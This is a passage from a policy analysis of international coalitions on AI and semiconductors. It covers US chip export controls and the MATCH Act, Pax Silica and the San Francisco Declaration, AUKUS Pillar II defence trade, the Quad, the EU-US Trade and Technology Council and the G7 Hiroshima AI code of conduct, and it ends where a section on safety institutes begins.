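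After 150 days the agencies would either certify that all these governments had adopted matching controls or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking verifiable steps. After that the United States would apply its own controls to exports from any country named. It would lift them once the country adopted matching controls, and reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

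The April text covers every immersion machine "regardless of overlay", so the limits of 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres would no longer matter. ASML could not sell the 1980i even to a Chinese factory making older chips, although existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. ASML would also have little chance of escaping American jurisdiction by using fewer American parts, because the text covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and even products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology.

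Lawmakers have since softened the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that they dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool. Faisal adds that the earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new text would require it to get American permission.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Five other European Union governments backed the Dutch on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story.

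### A club without a charter

The three governments act as a denial club, but they have no charter, secretariat or common list, and they take no votes. Each can change its rules at any time. In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) records in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and its allies had no formal say. They also had no formal say in the remote-access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS invited comments only once the rule was in force.

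Members also can't easily leave. If the Netherlands repealed its controls, it would risk losing the exemption it earned by aligning, and American rules could again apply to ASML directly. That risk removes much of the temptation that Japan faced in the example of the two toolmakers. In Nordhaus's climate club, all the members share the target and impose the penalty, whereas here the United States largely sets the target and controls the penalty. Membership is therefore only partly voluntary, so the group doesn't fully fit the usual definition of a club.

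The lack of a common procedure also causes delays. The Dutch controls on immersion machines began almost eleven months after the first American ones, and the Dutch took another eleven months to match the American limit on the 1980i. Chinese factories used the delays to stock up, and China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. The MATCH Act's deadline would shorten such delays by leaving allies even less choice.

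### How much the controls have held China back

The effect is clearest for extreme ultraviolet machines, which China can't legally obtain. Chhabra reports that without these machines China struggles to produce advanced chips on a large scale. The controls still allow a good deal of trade in other machines. Faisal reports that ASML still expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

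Šefčovič says nothing leaks through Europe's controls, while the MATCH Act's sponsors say China exploits gaps in the current system. Both could be right. European governments may enforce their rules well, but those rules still allow sales and servicing that Congress wants to stop.

Chhabra also estimates that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones in late 2025, and that companies made probably about a hundred times as many of them. Multiplying the two figures suggests a gap of 400 to 1 in computing power, which would put Chinese production at 0.25 percent of the American-designed total. Epoch AI projected that Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, an upper limit sixteen times as high as that share.

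The figures cover different years and companies, and Chhabra's description of the difference in numbers as "two orders of magnitude" is imprecise. Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, which favours tighter export controls, took the chip figures from testimony by the American officials who run those controls. Epoch AI's projection is probably the better guide, but on either figure China makes far less AI computing power than the United States and its allies.

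CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* is more sceptical about what the controls achieved, arguing that BIS repeatedly underestimated China's ability to get round technical limits. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though very inefficiently, and manufacturers could understate how fast their chips exchanged data. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the American controls aimed to hold China at about 14 nanometres. The phone showed that SMIC could make such chips, but this is compatible with Chhabra's point that China can't make enough of them.

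China's developers also use smuggled, imported and rented American chips, and their best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed models available to the public. The controls have therefore held back China's chip factories much more than its AI models. Nobody knows how much more advanced those models would be if China had faced no controls since 2022.

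## Pax Silica, the United States-led supply-chain coalition

Whereas export controls limit what China can buy from the United States and its allies, Pax Silica focuses more on finding or building other sources for what they buy from China, such as refined minerals. Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary of state for economic affairs, founded the coalition. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* traces the thinking behind it to Helberg's 2021 book *The Wires of War*, which treats competition with China over the hardware and supply chains behind digital technology as the most important contest.

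### From seven signatories to 25

Helberg launched the coalition in Washington on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a short declaration. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part, and Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD sent guests. Qatar and the Emirates had become the eighth and ninth signatories by late January, as the Hudson Institute noted when it hosted Helberg.

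The criteria for joining Pax Silica seem to be unclear to anyone outside the State Department. *Pax Silica: Can It Stop China?*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, criticizes this lack of clarity but notes that most founding members have something the AI supply chain needs, such as Japan's chemicals and optics or Australia's minerals. Money also counts. GovCon Exec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* reports that when Norway joined, Helberg pointed to its mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world.

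The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from mines and power stations to frontier models. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects, "seek" to build data centres and networks free from the control of countries of concern, and say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also consider it important to coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, which could one day make Pax Silica similar to the allied chip controls. The text has no targets, deadlines or budget, and no procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing.

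Little about Pax Silica was new. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists several earlier American efforts to build supply chains with allies, including the Minerals Security Partnership of 2022. The Elcano Royal Institute sees the declaration mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, because it adds no new chip policy.

### The Washington summit of June 2026

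India, Finland, Sweden, Norway and the Philippines joined during the first half of 2026. The largest group joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined there, and the European Commission signed for the EU. Helberg expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to follow that week, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

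| Date | Signatories | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | The launch |
| Late January 2026 | 9 | Qatar and the Emirates added |
| 24 June 2026 | 24 | Helberg's count, including countries about to sign |
| August 2026 | 25 | ITIF's count |

The last two totals probably differ because one more country signed at the summit than Helberg had expected. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties on the first day, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department named ten on the second day.

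Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives a larger membership figure of 35, but ITIF explains that this is the number of countries that signed a separate text at the summit, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. At least ten of them had therefore not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) describes the joint statement's approach to regulating AI as "pro-growth and pro-innovation", and MLex summarises it as a choice of growth over strict rules, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety club would ask of its members.

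France was the most vocal European critic of Pax Silica. Tao cites a Euronews report that French officials called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's plan to rely less on foreign technology. The European Commission argued that international cooperation would help the EU achieve this, and noted that it had just adopted measures to strengthen Europe's chip industry. It also stressed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force.

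The Commission signed at an awkward time, on 25 June, when the American block on Anthropic's two strongest models still applied to every ally. Europe received no exemption, despite the declaration's promise of access for trusted partners.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Helberg later asked members for somewhat more. On 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a founders' retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the seven original signatories, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. None of the countries that had joined in June signed it.

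凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the State Department's text and European and British newspapers, sets out the two main definitions. "Sensitive technology" includes software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the parts, raw materials and manufacturing methods needed to produce them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms. A lithography machine clearly falls under these definitions, and a power station or a shipment of raw minerals might too. Helberg explained that the definitions were broad because a chip's design, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He told the Financial Times that the signatories now regarded protecting all of them as a shared responsibility.

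The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology

The signatories did not adopt a common list of controlled goods or accept a binding duty to restrict exports to China, which the text does not name. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The agreement's effect will depend on the working groups, especially the one on technology security, which would be the natural place to draw up a common list.

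That possibility seems to have worried Europeans. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments objected to the vague definitions and feared losing the freedom to make their own rules. Under such definitions, the United States could cite supply-chain security to press for almost any new restriction. EU governments had a recent reason to be suspicious, because the Biden administration's plan to ration AI chips had put some EU members in a lower tier than others.

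The Trump administration wanted to call the technology "superintelligence". The Commission, whose own law regulates "artificial intelligence", asked for a clarification. Under a footnote in the final text, "superintelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, but they had not finished coordinating in time for it to sign on the 15th. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week. It is unclear whether they did. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily still described the signatories as the United States and nine others, which is weak evidence that the Europeans had not yet signed. The Netherlands would be the most important absence, because the declaration would then leave out ASML, the tightest chokepoint in the supply chain.

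### Money announced and money spent

The State Department announced on 26 March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the money or that the department had spent any. Even the full $250 million would be small for this industry, since the biggest American technology companies spend that much on computing clusters in a little over three hours at this year's rate. The fund could matter more if it attracts other investors. Bean mentions proposed contributions from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates.

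The most developed project is Pax Pass, a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would compare shipping manifests, customs declarations and other commercial records, use AI to estimate which shipments are risky, and speed up the rest. Customs officers would still make the decisions under national law. The system might also catch smuggled chips by exposing mismatches like the one between Malaysian and Chinese trade records.

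The State Department invited bids for Pax Pass on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. It offered up to $50 million for Panama and a possible extension to other countries, although the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that the discrepancy does not prove the money was missing. By 17 November, the publication had not been able to verify any award. Bean writes of a request for $50 billion, presumably a slip for $50 million.

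The plan for industrial hubs is furthest along in the Philippines, where the government and the United States want to build a site on the island of Luzon for AI, chip packaging and mineral processing. Its size is uncertain. Bean gives 40,000 acres, but Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, compares it to 3,000 football fields, which would be about 4,000 acres. Bean also says the partnerships with American and multinational companies still need to be finalised.

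Many Filipinos oppose the hub. Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila on 13 August, and Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the project around the time of the San Francisco signing. The project has therefore hurt the Philippine government politically before bringing it any benefit.

| Offer | What the United States announced | What is known to have followed |
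|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in foreign aid, as an intention | No verified appropriation or spending |
| Pax Pass | Up to $50 million, starting in Panama | No verified award by 17 November 2026 |
| Luzon hub | A site for AI, chip packaging and minerals | Company partnerships not final; large protests |
| Foundry School | AI courses developed with Stanford University | Bean counts it among the few tangible results |

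### What a member would miss

Pax Silica looks weak when judged by Nordhaus's four conditions for a club, mainly because it has little to share. Members get meetings, a place in the working groups and perhaps an early chance at projects, but the projects are not reserved for them. Bean notes, for example, that the second phase of Pax Pass includes Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica.

Members probably want access to American chips and models most. The Emirates have offered to build a platform to verify where advanced American chips are and who is using them, probably to reassure Washington about selling the country more. But the Commerce Department decides who gets chips, and membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access. Singapore, a member since the first day, came under the department's new licence rule four days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. It was treated the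 same as Brazil, which has joined China's WAICO.

States therefore lose little by staying out. Canada attended the launch as a guest and has not become a member. It could still sell minerals to American companies, and the November licence rule did not single it out. A common export-control list that exempted members would change this by giving them an advantage over outsiders.

Members also pay no fee and do not have to adopt any rule, so even small benefits can make joining worthwhile. The most likely drawback, and the one that worries the Europeans, is that Washington could later treat the broad language of the declarations as a promise. Members might also have to replace Chinese equipment to have only "trusted" networks, although under the text they can decide when and how.

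A government that left Pax Silica would probably lose more in American goodwill than in anything the coalition itself provides. That could be a strong reason for a small ally to stay, but it would apply to almost any group led by the United States. Panama would have more to lose if Pax Pass were running and its ports depended on the faster checks, as would a mining country with a long-term contract to supply members' factories. Until such arrangements exist, countries can belong to both Pax Silica and a rival organisation, as Kazakhstan does.

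In terms of the ten-state example, states give up and gain almost nothing by joining. The coalition's growth from seven signatories to 25 in eight months therefore shows that Helberg is good at recruiting, but it is little evidence that members have changed their policies. The G7's Climate Club grew quickly for much the same reason.

### The case for loose commitments

Bean acknowledges that critics call the coalition non-binding and unfocused, but he still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. He describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which all members sign the same general declaration and the United States then makes a separate agreement with each, based on what it can offer, whether minerals, factories, ports or money. A single treaty would have had to suit Japan, Qatar and Panama equally well, and would have taken far longer. The Commission might not have signed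 a binding text, given how much trouble it had with a non-binding one.

This is a reasonable argument for starting loosely. A club's founders can first build projects that members would be sorry to lose, then tighten the rules. The San Francisco Declaration was the first attempt at tightening, and it asked only for wider cooperation under broad definitions. Ten of 25 members signed on the day. The Europeans hesitated, but they objected more to the drafting than to the aim, so a stricter text may still be possible. Washington would be better placed to ask for more if the fund had paid for something first.

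Bean seems to agree about the order. He wanted to see concrete results, such as investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction or money in the American budget, by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. A Senate committee has since asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but the request commits no money to the coalition.

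## AUKUS Pillar II, the Quad and the Trade and Technology Council

Most of the states behind Pax Silica had already worked together on AI in three older groups. AUKUS Pillar II is a military technology partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Quad joins Australia, India, Japan and the United States, mostly for civilian projects in the Indo-Pacific. The Trade and Technology Council was a forum for ministers from the United States and the European Union. Only AUKUS gives its members a legal benefit that outsiders lack, which is permission to trade most defence goods with each other without individual export licences.

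### AI and autonomy trials under AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first pillar is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second covers six fields, which the Australian Department of Defence lists as quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, and autonomy and AI. The AI is mostly software that helps crews and drones find and identify targets, and has little to do with frontier models.

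David Nockels, who runs Australia's part of Pillar II, described several trials in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026). In July 2025 the partners ran AI algorithms on an Australian P-8 patrol aircraft for the first time. The software sorted data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. The partners also loaded jointly developed AI models onto robotic systems to show how these could disrupt a landing from the sea. Operators in Australia steered Excalibur, a large British underwater drone, through British waters. Late in 2025 the partners tested about 30 industry products off Australia's east coast. Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported another demonstration in October 2026.

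Nockels gave no figures for how well any of this worked and said that much of Pillar II is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the software on the P-8 found submarines faster than its crew would have. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published on 3 December 2026, warns that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment into military hands. Bryce Barros, who wrote it, would judge Pillar II by how long it takes to get from an agreed military need to first use, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

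### Defence trade without licences

American law normally requires a company to get a licence before it sends a weapon, a component or a technical drawing abroad. Since September 2024 the three governments have waived this requirement for most defence trade among themselves. The final rule, in the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), has three main conditions. The transfer must stay within the three countries. Everyone involved must be a registered American company, a British or Australian "authorised user" that the governments have vetted, or a government agency. And the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.

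Britain and Australia changed their own rules in return. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* explains that Britain issued a general licence for the other two countries, while Australia passed a law creating offences that took effect in March 2025. One offence is passing controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Australia thus made it easier to share such technology with its two partners and harder to share it with many other countries, as one would expect of a club.

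By mid-2026 about 620 Australian organisations had registered, and they had exported over $460 million (presumably Australian dollars) of goods and technology under the exemption. That figure overstates the exemption's effect, because companies would have made some of these sales with a licence anyway. British companies seem less interested. The State Department counted just over 700 authorised users in the two countries together in December 2025, so most were probably Australian.

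The exclusions affect a minority of licence requests, but they can still hold up joint projects. The State Department checked its list of excluded items against real licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that about 18 percent would not have qualified for the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is short for a single shipment, but a joint project that needed ten such licences one after another would wait five and a half months. The excluded items are also the most sensitive ones, which partners in advanced weapons most want to share. For example, Pillar II's first big project is to develop payloads for underwater drones, and classified payloads of this kind are on the list.

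Defence ministers promised in May 2026 to take "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs reviewed the rules after that meeting and found no published change. Australia has been lobbying Congress to use the annual defence bill to loosen the rules on missile technology, which the exemption also largely excludes.

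Nor does the exemption protect Britain and Australia from other American controls, such as the June 2026 block on Anthropic's models.

### The American review and the first joint project

Pillar II has no voting rule or secretariat, so nothing happens until all three governments agree. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that his late 2024 review for the British government had found too many ideas in Pillar II and recommended concentrating people and money on a few. He said the list had been cut to about four, which Australia had accepted, but in November 2025 they were still on hold in Washington until the Pentagon finished a review of AUKUS.

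Others shared Lovegrove's view that the programme was too diffuse. The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused, it may become just a pile* (2025) cites Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel, who called the priority areas "too broad and unfocused".

The Pentagon finished its review in December 2025, after nearly six months. The Trump administration kept the submarine plan, although supporters of AUKUS had feared it would withdraw. The review had identified critical deadlines for all three countries, the American congressman Joe Courtney said in The Nightly's *Pentagon AUKUS report*. John Healey, then the British defence secretary, said it had concentrated on the submarines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Concern US would pull back from AUKUS abandoned after review*. The Pillar II proposals had also been on hold until the review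 finished.

By April 2026, British MPs were losing patience with Pillar II. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress inadequate and said the pillar was rapidly losing credibility. The committee wanted the United States and Australia to appoint their own special representatives, and suggested a joint secretariat.

A month later the three defence ministers announced the first "signature project", payloads for underwater drones. Healey admitted that "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little". Each country will first develop a different kind of payload that fits the others' drones and offer to sell it to them, and joint development will come later. Britain has promised £150 million, and deliveries should start in 2027, about six years after the governments announced AUKUS.

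Australia pays for its share of Pillar II from its ordinary defence budget. Nockels defends this, arguing that it gives each technology an owner in the armed forces who wants to use it, whereas separate innovation programmes often produce things nobody buys. The arrangement also makes it hard to see how much anyone is spending on Pillar II.

### Whether to admit Japan

In September 2024 the AUKUS leaders named maritime autonomy as a first area in which they might work with Japan, and began talks with Canada, New Zealand and South Korea (The Japan Times, 2024). Ten months later Japan took part in a trial, having previously attended only as an observer, according to *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2025). Participants used sound signals to communicate with drones underwater, so that the drones could receive new tasks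 without surfacing.

Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argues for admitting Japan before the other candidates because Japan has a bigger market and a more advanced innovation economy than Canada or New Zealand, and South Korea is more concerned with North Korea than with China. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told MPs that expansion could go ahead only where it clearly benefited Britain and the existing partners, the UK Defence Journal reported. The Defence Committee wanted all expansion paused until the three partners had made tangible progress.

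The committee's worry makes sense when every member has a veto. Suppose each government has an 80 percent chance of approving a given project, independently of the others. Three governments would then all agree 51 percent of the time, four 41 percent, and all seven members and candidates 21 percent. Inviting Japan to single projects avoids this problem because Japan gets no veto over other projects.

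But joining a project doesn't qualify a country for the trade exemption, which covers a transfer only if every party to it is an authorised user. An Australian company that wanted to send a sensor built from American designs to Japan for a joint trial would need permission from Washington. The State Department rejected a proposal, made during the consultation on the rule, for a general licence for such transfers to other close allies. It also declined to extend the new exemption to Canada, which has an older one, because Congress had named only Britain and Australia. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney warns that separate AUKUS standards for security and export controls could leave Japan in a lower tier, except in a few specific projects.

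### The Quad's technology work

The Quad has no charter or secretariat either. Its four governments decide by consensus, announce their agreements in joint statements, and carry them out through their own ministries. The leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies at their first summit, held by video in March 2021. That September they published principles for designing and using technology, which committed members to little beyond shared values such as openness and privacy.

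The Quad's later work was more practical. Its members compared positions on technical standards, including for AI, and supported a mobile network in Palau that can combine equipment from different suppliers instead of relying on one company such as Huawei. In September 2024, at a summit in Wilmington, Delaware, they announced just over $7.5 million for joint research on AI, robotics and sensors in farming. They also agreed to cooperate when chip supplies are disrupted.

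These projects gave the members little that they could withhold from non-members. Farmers elsewhere can use the published research, and Palau, which got the network, is not a member. The Quad adopted no common controls on chips or models. India had long avoided alliances and bought many of its weapons from Russia, so it was an unlikely member of a group with binding export rules.

India was to host the next Quad summit in 2025, but relations between Washington and New Delhi deteriorated that summer, and the year ended without a summit. In August the Trump administration raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil. India's government also rejected Trump's claim to have brokered the May ceasefire between India and Pakistan.

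Work below the level of leaders was less affected. The four foreign ministers had met in Washington in July 2025 and started an initiative on critical minerals. Relations improved in February 2026, when the United States agreed to lower the tariffs. The quarrel did not end the four members' cooperation on technology. All of them signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, but they did so as members of Pax Silica, and the working groups it proposes cover many of the same subjects as the Quad's.

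### The Trade and Technology Council

The European Union and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, after years of disputes over tariffs and digital rules. Three members of the American cabinet and two senior European commissioners chaired it, and officials met in ten working groups. Both sides had to agree to any outcome, and each kept full control of its own laws.

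In December 2022 the council adopted a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI that covered common terms, cooperation on technical standards, and shared ways to measure and track risks. Experts started with the terms, publishing definitions of 65 of them in May 2023 and a revised list a year later. Shared definitions are useful because regulators can't compare two tests for bias, for example, if they define bias differently. But neither side agreed to accept the other's tests, so the roadmap didn't make it easier for companies to enter either market. A company that had satisfied American guidance still had to meet the EU's AI law separately. The definitions were also a public good, because anyone could read them.

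The council's talks on export controls had a clearer result. Officials had been meeting for several months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and both sides said those meetings helped them impose similar controls on exports to Russia within days. The council played a much smaller part in the chip controls on China. National governments, not the European Commission, grant export licences in the EU, so the United States negotiated directly with the Dutch government over ASML's machines.

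The council's ministers last met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Elections that year changed the leadership on both sides, and the Trump administration preferred tariffs and direct bargaining. It also objected to European digital laws that the council was meant to keep from causing conflict. Neither side had much to lose by letting the meetings lapse, because the council had not lowered tariffs and had failed to settle the main trade disputes of its time, over steel and American subsidies for electric cars.

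Some of the council's subjects came up again in the 2025 EU-US trade deal. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with American ones. The council had treated such matters as a joint project between equals, but in 2025 the EU was negotiating under threat of higher tariffs.

### Habits of cooperation

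| Group | Benefit that outsiders lack | Dependence on leaders | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS Pillar II | Licence-free defence trade; joint trials and equipment | Leaders started it, and projects stall when one government hesitates | Exemptions in all three legal systems; trials; a project due to deliver from 2027 |
| The Quad | Very little | High for summits, lower for officials' work | Cooperation on minerals and technology, partly through Pax Silica |
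| Trade and Technology Council | Almost none | High; the ministers who ran it left office | Published AI terms; some talks on technology security |

Defenders of such groups argue against judging them only by what they deliver. Through regular meetings, officials learn whom to call and what the other side can accept, which helps when something urgent happens. The controls on Russia are good evidence for this view. Although nobody had planned the council for that purpose, the two sides would probably have taken longer without it.

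Its AI work supports the argument less. Three years after the two sides published their shared definitions, the Commission still had to ask Washington to clarify the word "superintelligence" in the San Francisco Declaration. The experts who wrote the definitions had no say in the matter, and a new American administration had little reason to consult a non-binding list.

AUKUS has survived changes of government in all three countries, which seems to show that working together builds habits of cooperation. But its members had been sharing intelligence since the 1940s, so their trust may have led to AUKUS rather than resulted from it. Even with this familiarity, Lovegrove thought that all three governments had lost some of their central leadership and knowledge of the programme as key officials left.

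The trade exemption lasted better than the political attention. Congress had written it into law in 2023, and the Trump administration completed the American rule in December 2025, with minor changes, just after reviewing the whole partnership. By then hundreds of companies had registered to use it. Ending it would require changing the law or the rule, and those companies would have to apply for licences again, whereas the Trade and Technology Council could end simply because nobody arranged another meeting.

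## The G7 and the network of AI safety institutes

The G7's AI work and the network of AI safety institutes deal with risks that outsiders share, which makes them closer to safety clubs than AUKUS or Pax Silica are. Members give up little to belong. They publish most of what they produce and have no members-only benefit comparable to the AUKUS trade exemption.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That October they agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions for developers, including looking for dangerous abilities before and after they release a model, publishing the model's limits, protecting its weights from theft, sharing information about incidents and helping people recognise AI-generated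 content. Each company decides how to carry out these actions. The code sets no level of risk that would stop a release, and no government enforces it.

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to find a way to monitor the code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they find and manage risks. It posts their answers online. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports from the first round, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

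The OECD's analysis of these reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But the companies were describing their own work. The OECD's list of reports carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not verify them and that filing one does not certify that a company follows the code.

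In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with a simpler form for small companies and separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI. By 19 November, 35 organisations had filed reports for 2026. Ten were French, eight Japanese and seven American, and none was Chinese. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to report, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had done so. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not yet reported, though the OECD accepts reports at any time.

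Many of the new reports come from companies that don't train large models. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has filed one, and so has a Korean preparatory school. These reports may help customers choose a supplier, but their growing number is poor evidence that frontier developers have become more careful.

Companies that report get recognition under a Hiroshima Process brand. The OECD can withhold this small reward from companies that don't report, but not easily from careless companies that do, because nobody checks their answers. Customers can learn something about a company's safety from the brand only if careless companies find it harder to earn.

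### The Friends Group

Japan opened the Hiroshima Process to other governments in May 2024 by setting up the Friends Group, whose members support the "spirit" of the process. Members do not have to write the code into law or persuade any company to report. The group started with at least 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and had 66 by March 2026.

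That month it held its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo. About half the members came, and nine sent ministers, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Brazil, which later joined China's WAICO, attended as an observer four months before WAICO was founded.

The members adopted an action plan that consists mostly of workshops, seminars and web pages, all of them voluntary. In the plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) also promises a study of how different countries' AI rules fit together, led by Japan, Singapore and the Korean preparatory school. One item, the AI courses that the World Bank and Japan will run in Japan for Friends Group members, comes close to a club good and gives a state with few AI specialists a modest reason to join.

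### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI also grew out of the G7. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's panel of climate scientists. The first Trump administration resisted because it feared heavy regulation, but changed its mind in 2020, partly to counter China. The partnership began that June with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union.

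Governments in the Global Partnership on AI nominated experts to working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts, and the OECD hosted the secretariat. By 2023 the partnership had 29 members, but its work overlapped with the OECD's. The two merged their AI work in July 2024 under the partnership's name, bringing together 44 countries.

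Members now help steer the OECD's AI work, and anyone can read the results. The original expert centres, joined by one in Tokyo, still work together as a network. Under the Friends Group's plan, the centres are to help set up student communities in developing countries, a role far from that of the scientific panel Canada and France had in mind.

Members lost little in the merger because the partnership had offered them few benefits of its own. Members can also work with China. Brazil and Serbia, for example, belonged to the partnership when they signed the WAICO agreement.

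### What the G7 agreed in Évian

The G7 summit of June 2026 is better known for the lunch with AI executives than for anything the leaders signed. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) notes that the lunch was only the second formal session with company leaders at a summit in the group's 52 years. The first, in 2011, was about the internet.

AI takes up one paragraph of the G7 leaders' statement on economic growth. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing what frontier models could mean for banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information and encouraged their cybersecurity agencies to talk more. The paragraph requires no tests and does not mention the Hiroshima code. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement.

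The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto found that digital commitments accounted for a smaller share of the summit's total than the year before, when they were 47 percent, but argued that their substance more than made up for the decline. The tasks for finance ministers and cyber experts hardly support that view. The meeting with the executives may have been more useful than the text, since it brought the people who build frontier models together with seven governments that might one day regulate them.

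According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, but they did not announce one. The scheme would have given the G7 a real club good, which its members badly wanted during the American block, but the United States would have been the only supplier.

### From safety institutes to a measurement network

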